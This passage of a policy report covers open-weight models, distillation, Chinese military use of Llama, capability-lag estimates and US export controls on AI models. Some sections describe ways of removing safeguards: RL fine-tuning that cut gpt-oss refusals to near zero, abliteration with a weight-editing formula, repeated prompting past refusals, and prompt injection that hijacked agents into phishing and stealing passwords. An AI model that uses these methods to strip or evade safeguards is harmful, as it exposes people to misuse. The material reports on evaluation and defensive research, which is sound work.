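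They would at least know about it, whereas a customer secretly moved to a weaker model sees no error message and has nothing to appeal. The agencies list round-the-clock use as a warning sign, but a company that processes documents automatically shows the same pattern. If its provider wrongly suspected it, the company might conclude that the model was bad, or rely on an answer that the provider had deliberately made wrong. Since Anthropic reports such a large reduction with blocking it discloses, providers should have to show that secret alteration achieves more before they use it on customers they only suspect.

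The agencies recognise the danger for research and say providers should tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's responses. This helps only researchers and evaluators the provider knows about. An independent researcher who sends thousands of test questions from a new account looks much like a distiller, and could unknowingly publish scores for a weaker model.

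## American open weights in China

Hiding reasoning traces and altering answers protect a model only while it stays on its developer's servers. Meta gave up this protection when it began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and researchers tied to the Chinese military adapted one of the models.

### How Chinese developers used Llama

A developer can borrow a model's design, meaning its arrangement of layers and calculations, without using its weights. Meta described Llama's design in a paper, and DeepSeek largely followed it for its first large language model. The Beijing start-up 01.AI did the same for Yi-34B, released in November 2023. After an outside engineer noticed that 01.AI had renamed two of Llama's components, the company agreed to restore the original names. Both companies trained their own weights from scratch, so they still needed chips for pretraining, but the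 borrowed design saved them some experimentation and let them use software written for Llama.

Starting from the weights saves the pretraining too. Some Chinese teams added Chinese characters to Llama's vocabulary and continued its training on Chinese text, and DeepSeek used two Llama models as students of R1. Meta trained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule

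$$C \approx 6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 110,000 chip-hours at the working rate used earlier. That would be a large saving for a university laboratory. It would be a small one for DeepSeek, which used about 21 times as much to pretrain V3.

### The military papers

The best-known military project is ChatBIT, a model for intelligence work. Six researchers from three institutions built it on Llama, according to the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

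The researchers fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records. If each record had 500 tokens, one pass would take a single chip less than three hours. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, explains that Chinese researchers also used a cheap method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction:

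$$W' = W + BA$$

Here W is one of the model's tables of weights, which can be 5,120 by 5,120 in the 13-billion-weight Llama. B has 5,120 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 5,120 columns. With r = 8, the researchers would train 81,920 new numbers for this table instead of its 26 million weights.

ChatBIT's reputation is based on very little evidence. Its developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama model, and reported higher scores on BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. A model trained on similar military dialogues can therefore score well by matching their wording. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not.

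The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta's open-source Llama model* reports that the model, ChatBIT, allegedly reached 90% of GPT-4's performance, but the figure comes from a claim about a different model, Vicuna. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on military questions, but that doesn't show that it came close to GPT-4.

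Its base model was far behind GPT-4, though sources differ on which version of Llama it was. Pomfret and Pang identify it as Llama 2, while Cheung describes a model trained on one trillion tokens, which fits the original Llama of February 2023. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Meta reported 46.9% for the original 13-billion-parameter Llama, 54.8% for the Llama 2 model of the same size, and 86.4% for GPT-4. By 2024 Alibaba had published its own model of similar size, so the Chinese military did not depend on Meta for one.

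Other papers describe more specialised uses. Researchers at the state aviation company AVIC had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while smaller agents trained with reinforcement learning reacted moment by moment. Cheung reports that this raised the score for successful jamming by about 25–31% in a simulation. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises, and police researchers studied using it to process reports.

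Cheung concludes that such work is improving China's defence capabilities. The papers show serious interest, but a simulation and a favourable comparison with Vicuna are weak evidence of military benefit. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and its developers did not say whether anyone had put it into service. The clearest gain was privacy, because a military institute can run an open-weight model on its own offline computers and give it sensitive documents, which it could hardly do with ChatGPT.

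### Meta's reply

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised and violated its acceptable use policy, which bans military and espionage applications. It also said the researchers had used an outdated version. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

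She was right that so little text could not teach ChatBIT much that was new, but s1 later showed that a capable base model may need very few examples. The small data set is therefore only part of the reason to doubt ChatBIT, and the age and size of its base model matter more.

Meta had no practical way to enforce its policy. The PLA researchers didn't need an account that Meta could close, and a lawsuit against a military institute in China would have had little chance of success. Cheung calls the licence restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, points out that users can modify a released model for purposes its developer prohibits.

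### OpenAI's gpt-oss and its tests

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told CNBC that month that one factor in the decision was the prospect of the world building mostly on Chinese open models. The release also served customers who wanted to run a model on their own hardware.

OpenAI could not withdraw the weights after release, so it first tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team played the attacker against the 120b model. The team assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a chip budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

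The team first removed the model's safeguards by using RL to reward answers that complied with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to 0% while preserving the model's scores on tests such as GPQA. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and taught it to find errors that another OpenAI model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles set in deliberately vulnerable systems.

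The resulting model generally performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, but scored one point higher on one biology test. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3–5 points higher than a version of R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at correcting laboratory protocols.

OpenAI considered o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model at this level could give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach this level even after malicious fine-tuning.

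OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the Chinese models, so the comparison probably underestimates what attackers could do with them and overstates how much gpt-oss added.

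This test is more informative than checking whether the published version refuses harmful requests, but OpenAI designed it, ran it and decided what followed from the results. The method also compares each model with those already released, so each release raises the baseline for the next, and many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Chinese releases raise the baseline too, which makes further American ones easier to justify.

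One attempted safeguard had little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology-related data sets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

### What "unauthorised" means for a published model

The NSA, CISA and FBI count gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but the breaches they describe concern access through APIs, cloud platforms and resellers. Using a downloaded copy of gpt-oss requires none of these. OpenAI published it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, and does not restrict training other models on its output.

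If Moonshot used gpt-oss through a cloud company that forbids distillation, it could still have broken that company's terms. The agencies don't say how Moonshot got access to the model or what it did with the answers, so their inclusion of gpt-oss-20b does not by itself show wrongdoing.

gpt-oss may help explain why Kimi K3's reasoning traces resembled those of OpenAI's models in Ryan Greenblatt's test. Anyone can read gpt-oss's traces, so Moonshot could have lawfully learned that style from them, but the resemblance doesn't show that it did.

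Open weights don't always come with such broad permission. The Llama 2 licence forbade using the model's output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" in the resulting model's name. Whether distillation is authorised therefore depends on each version's licence. ChatBIT's developers broke a different Meta rule, the one against military use.

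### Why export rules do not reach published weights

American export rules cover technology and software as well as physical goods, but they generally exclude anything published. Unclassified technology or software counts as published when its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example by posting it on an open website. There are exceptions, including for some encryption software.

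The exclusion covers the published material, but not every related service. An American company may be free to post a model online and still need a licence to help a Chinese military institute adapt it.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 kept this exclusion while creating the first control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified the control by citing the risk that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support military intelligence, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The bureau used training compute as a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide to the rule, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025).

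The full text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) adds a second test. A closed model needed to exceed both the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a moving one, the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best published model. In simplified form, the rule controlled a closed model's weights if

$$C \geq \max(10^{26},\ C_{\text{open}})$$

where C is the compute used to train the closed model and C_open is the moving threshold. The bureau would thus not have restricted closed models that were no better than what anyone could download. As open models improved, it might have had to release more closed ones from control.

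The rule required a licence to export weights above both thresholds to any country. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partner countries if they stored the weights securely outside China and other restricted countries. Officials would normally have refused a licence to everyone else.

The bureau set strict storage conditions to prevent theft. If any connection was fast enough to leak all the weights within six months, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, secured API. For a 140-gigabyte file, that speed is about nine kilobytes per second, slightly faster than a dial-up modem. Yet the developer would have needed no licence to post the same file online for everyone. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirmed that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" the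 publication of open weights.

Kimi K3 also shows a weakness in the fixed threshold. By the earlier estimate, its pretraining took roughly a sixth as many operations as the threshold. The control would not have covered an equally capable closed American model trained with that much compute.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The bureau promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). In June 2026 the government used a separate order to restrict two closed Anthropic models.

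### Should American developers publish their weights?

Supporters of releasing open weights see it as a contest over whose technology the world builds on. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, predicted that industry, finance and commerce would adopt a global open standard for AI (Fortune, 2024). He argued that China would supply it if the United States did not. He made this case while promoting Llama for American national security work, days after the ChatBIT report.

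Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that closing models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal files that fit on a thumb drive, and that it would mainly hurt start-ups, universities and small businesses. The argument about theft is incomplete, since companies can improve their security and a thief does not usually share the file with everyone. But Zuckerberg is right that these groups are the first to lose access when a developer stops publishing its models.

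Open weights also make customers less dependent on one supplier. Customers can switch between hosting companies, or run the model themselves if its developer raises prices or withdraws it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend open models as a hedge for countries without a leading developer, partly because the June 2026 order abruptly cut allied users off from Anthropic's best models. Researchers can also study a model's weights and repeat a test on exactly the same version.

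Opponents reply that developers permanently give up their safeguards when they publish a model's weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI warned of "the removal of safeguards within the model", and OpenAI found in tests that a skilled team can remove them without making the model less capable. If researchers later discover a dangerous use, the developer can fix the next version but cannot recall the old one. ChatBIT is also an example of Chinese military research benefiting from an American company's investment in training, though the result was modest.

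How much a release helps China depends on what Chinese developers already have. An American model no better than Kimi K3 would give them little, but a much stronger one would give them capabilities they would otherwise have to develop or distil. The case for publication is therefore strongest for models at or slightly above the level of the best Chinese open ones, provided the developer tests them as OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Clegg's argument about standards also supports releasing models at that level, because few developers will choose an American open model that is clearly worse than a free Chinese one.

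Woodward and Rogoyski write that American companies such as Meta pioneered open weights, but that by 2026 Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Alibaba, had taken the lead. In August the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models, which reportedly does not cover open-weight ones. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests the administration may want more American open models. If the framework does exclude open-weight models, it leaves out the ones for which review before release matters most.

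## Chinese open weights in the United States and elsewhere

As Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models, capabilities began to flow from China to the United States as well. American companies and researchers now run Chinese models, fine-tune them and train their own models on the Chinese models' answers. Most of this is authorised, and some of those doing it say so openly.

### How widely people use Chinese models

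CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. It credited DeepSeek's R1 model with increasing the use of Chinese models generally.

Some Chinese releases were less popular. A month after its release in November 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to CAISI. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads as R1 in its first month, so an American developer could still attract a large audience with a good open model. Kimi K2 Thinking's size probably explains part of the difference, because it needs a server, while the smaller of the two gpt-oss models runs on a good home computer.

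Download counts are a poor guide to use. One company may download the same files hundreds of times for automated tests, while another downloads them once and serves a million customers. Download counts also leave out everyone who uses a model through an app or API. Some analysts instead count derivatives, the fine-tuned versions that people publish, but this misses versions that companies keep private. Token counts from an aggregator measure actual use, but only by that aggregator's customers.

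The early downloads of R1 may have reflected curiosity as much as need. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper draws a reasonable contrast with Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which it describes as capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

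Price is another attraction. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran long hacking tests of 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. But Opus is expensive. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

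### American models built on Chinese ones

Thinking Machines Lab, an American company led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Inkling is an open-weight model with 975 billion weights, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, *Inkling*, 2026).

Thinking Machines disclosed that it had used other developers' open models to make some of the training data. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) names Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as one of them. According to Raschka's summary of the company's technical account, Thinking Machines used this data for supervised fine-tuning at the start of post-training. It then spent most of its post-training compute on RL, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

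Thinking Machines had already pretrained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took

$$C \approx 6 \times (4.1 \times 10^{10}) \times (4.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or about 7.7 million chip-hours at the working rate used earlier. Kimi's answers replaced none of this. They gave the model a better starting point for RL, which is also what distillation did for the Chinese models described earlier. Thinking Machines did this even though it trained Inkling on Nvidia's latest hardware, so a shortage of chips isn't the only reason to distil. It is also simply convenient.

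It is unclear how much the Kimi data improved Inkling, because the company didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without it, and Willison found almost nothing of interest in the company's documentation on training data. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on Claude's answers, which is possible given Anthropic's allegations, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's skill through Kimi.

China's Commerce Ministry has claimed that the United States "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to a Reuters report cited in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Inkling is a confirmed example, but one disclosed case doesn't establish that the practice is extensive. It also doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, since Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes K2.5's weights as unrestricted.

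Other Americans start directly from Chinese weights. Researchers, many of them at Stanford, built s1 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer political questions the original avoided. Perplexity said the change left R1's reasoning ability intact.

### Estimates of the lag

Evaluators have put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The best open models in these comparisons are Chinese. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out in June 2026.

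| Evaluator and date | Skills tested | Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | The best available on each day | Varies | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
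| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

Epoch AI based its estimate on its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the index on repeated random samples of the benchmark scores. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

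That test favors open models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch's method may still count K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, or with a newer model, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

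Epoch also measured an average gap of eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag therefore doesn't mean that an American laboratory would gain those eight points in four months of work.

AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from work for a novice to work for an expert with more than ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The longer test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI regards this comparison as weaker evidence because it used only a few such networks.

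For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed. It is doubtful that it will keep narrowing, because two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has recorded in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 matched only models from before those jumps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind in cyber skills, though it uses a different set of tests.

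### Why the real lag may be longer

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and they included two whose questions developers could not simply look up. Some of the scores, in percentages:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
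|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition maths) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security puzzles) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only to a few outsiders | 46 | 63 | 79 |

V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and falls well behind on the other three. A developer can get this pattern without cheating, by repeatedly adjusting its training until scores on well-known tests go up. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. But this kind of overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since V4 Pro also did badly on the security puzzles, which are public. The model may just be weaker at the skills that the last three tests measure.

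To combine the tests, CAISI treated models like students sitting an exam. If model i has ability $\theta_i$ and task j has difficulty $\delta_j$, the probability of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scaled ability so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 460-point lead that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

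An average score can also hide a serious weakness. SCSP puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch's index, a fairly small gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The leading American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while K3 did so in none.

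Closed developers may also be further ahead than their public models suggest. Epoch AI points out that leading laboratories don't always release their best models, so comparing release dates leaves out any models they use only internally.

Other biases make the closed models' lead look larger than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. For the capability tests of GLM-5.2 and K3, the evaluators also switched off the system safeguards on the American closed models. Members of the public can't do that, so the scores overstate the practical advantage of a closed model for someone who wants help with an attack.

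CAISI's position also calls for some caution, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented its DeepSeek evaluation in 2025 as proof that "American AI dominates". In later reports, CAISI credited DeepSeek with lower costs and Z.ai with better security than earlier Chinese models had, which fits that message less well.

### Security, refusals and censorship

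An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page, which the agent then follows instead of its user's request. In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents built on the most secure of three DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

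GLM-5.2 did much better the following summer. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, and it resisted attacks that CAISI developed automatically for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as American closed models. The weakness seen in 2025 was therefore not inherent in Chinese or open-weight models.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most hacking requests with an obviously malicious purpose, even when jailbroken, but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

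CAISI measured censorship by asking models political questions and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points their answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% in Chinese, similar to one of DeepSeek's R1 models, but with only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that uses Kimi to write code may never notice the censorship, but it would be a real problem for a Chinese-language news or education service, unless the service retrained the model as Perplexity did with R1.

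### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Downloaded weights don't come with the classifiers and account bans that protect a closed model. The remaining safeguard is the refusal behaviour that the developer trained into the weights, which OpenAI's team removed from gpt-oss with reinforcement learning. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals without changing the model, by repeating a refused request a few times.

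CAISI also mentions abliteration, a method that requires no training. The user runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, records the average internal state for each, and takes the difference. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction r that roughly represents refusing. The user then removes it from each table of weights W that contributes to the internal state:

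$$W' = W - r\,r^{\mathsf{T}} W$$

The altered tables can no longer push the model's state in that direction, so the model mostly stops refusing and otherwise behaves much as before. CAISI tested refusals only by prompting, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

A country that didn't train the model has few ways to respond. Its regulators can't stop an attacker by having Z.ai close an account, because the attacker doesn't need one. They can regulate domestic hosting companies, but that won't affect private copies. Most of the practical work is defensive. AISI treats open models' lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards.

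That time may be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working one-click exploits. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Software developers can reduce this risk by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them, whichever country the attacker's model comes from.

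Holding the weights also gives such a country some independence from foreign suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that smaller countries can realistically control how they run models, but not train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They also warn that the open-weight option is more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A government that relies on K3 today still depends on Moonshot, and on Beijing, for K3's successor.

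### Bans and American alternatives

Several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices soon after R1 came out. Australia did so in February 2025, and Texas and New York were among the first American states. These bans mainly stop employees from using DeepSeek's app and website, which send data to China. They do little about the weights, which an American cloud company can host without sending data to DeepSeek. For self-hosted models, testing for hijacking and political bias addresses the remaining risks more directly than a ban based on who developed the model.

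The Trump administration has also tried to encourage competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports American open models and directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese ones. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, to build open models for science.

Inkling is a commercial attempt at the same thing. Thinking Machines says the model is "not the strongest overall model available today" and offers it mainly as a base for customers to adapt. The Decoder places it ahead of open models from other American labs but behind the Chinese ones. That may be good enough for a company that plans to fine-tune on its own data, especially one that worries about where its next model will come from.

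### Signs that Beijing may restrict releases

China's Commerce Ministry has talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (July 2026). The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, a commentary on the report, notes that any limits might apply only to future models.

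On 17 July, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai. Some observers took this as a decision to keep publishing open weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that Xi went on to demand security and controllability, and concludes that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers models trained on important Chinese data and models that meet technical thresholds. The thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The public could comment until 15 November.

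K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, but by the earlier estimate its pretraining took only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. A future model like K3 would need approval before release if the final wording covers models that exceed any one threshold, but not if it covers only those that exceed all of them.

The draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. Foreign customers could still use the best Chinese models, but they would no longer have their own copies, and Beijing could cut off their access, as Washington did to users of Anthropic's models in June. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the supply, not a decision to do so.

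Chinese developers might also close their best models without being ordered to. Alibaba kept its top model proprietary in the spring of 2026, apparently for commercial reasons. A company that does this could still publish a smaller student model distilled from the closed one. The student would probably fall below the compute and size thresholds, though it might reach the top ten if it were good enough.

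## Export controls on model access and proposed sanctions for distillation

In June 2026, a month before reports that Beijing might limit foreign access to Chinese models, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. That order was about misuse of the models. Separately, the US government spent much of 2026 threatening to punish Chinese companies for distillation, but by early December it had apparently not penalised anyone for it.

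### The order of 12 June

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for exports the rules would otherwise allow. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. This letter covered every foreign person, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including people living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff.

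Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited two legal grounds. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls his use of the second odd, because he applied a provision about specific countries to the whole world and didn't say which military-intelligence uses the models would enable.

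The concern was that users could get past the models' safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to do this, which would let people find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identifies the company as Amazon and reports the administration's view that Anthropic had not responded seriously. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said other models shared them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. None of these accounts gives distillation as a reason for the order.

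Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had checked the identity of only some of them and could not tell Americans from foreigners at short notice.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said these organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the restrictions, though S&P Global calls the outcome a partial reversal. Anthropic had promised to work with officials on protocols and standards for the models, but Axios found it unclear how the company had resolved the original concern.

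Kessler also said that State, Defense and Energy officials, who review licence applications, don't have to approve letters of this kind. Four House members from both parties had already asked Lutnick about the process. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. The British tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that the best open model was still well behind on hacking, so the controls may have withheld a capability that foreign users couldn't download elsewhere. But Commerce didn't publish a comparison.

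The episode may affect other developers more than it affected Anthropic. A 2 June executive order had asked developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part.

For nearly three weeks the order stopped everyone, including distillers, from querying Fable 5, but older Claude models remained available. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, the order would have hindered honest foreign customers more than distillers, who already pose as eligible users.

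### Is answering a prompt an export?

Export rules cover sending controlled technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which someone releases technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count. An ordinary customer receives the model's answers but not its weights, so Commerce's order depends on treating access to those answers as an export or release of the model.

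BIS's past practice weighs against that reading. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule it added that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical access to it. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, as a sign that the bureau doesn't have this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

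Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to defend its position by arguing that access to a model could amount to release if enough of its answers can be used to reproduce its capabilities through distillation. The counterargument is that the rules for ordinary software exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

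The comparison with object code probably understates the case against Commerce, because object code contains the entire program, while a set of answers contains only samples of a model's behaviour. Commerce's argument is more plausible for 100 million coordinated requests than for a single question, but the order covered single questions too.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another legal basis, which is that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the dispute about release, because the customer plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on answers containing such information. Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, so even harmless answers, such as recipes, required a licence.

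Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to rule on that argument.

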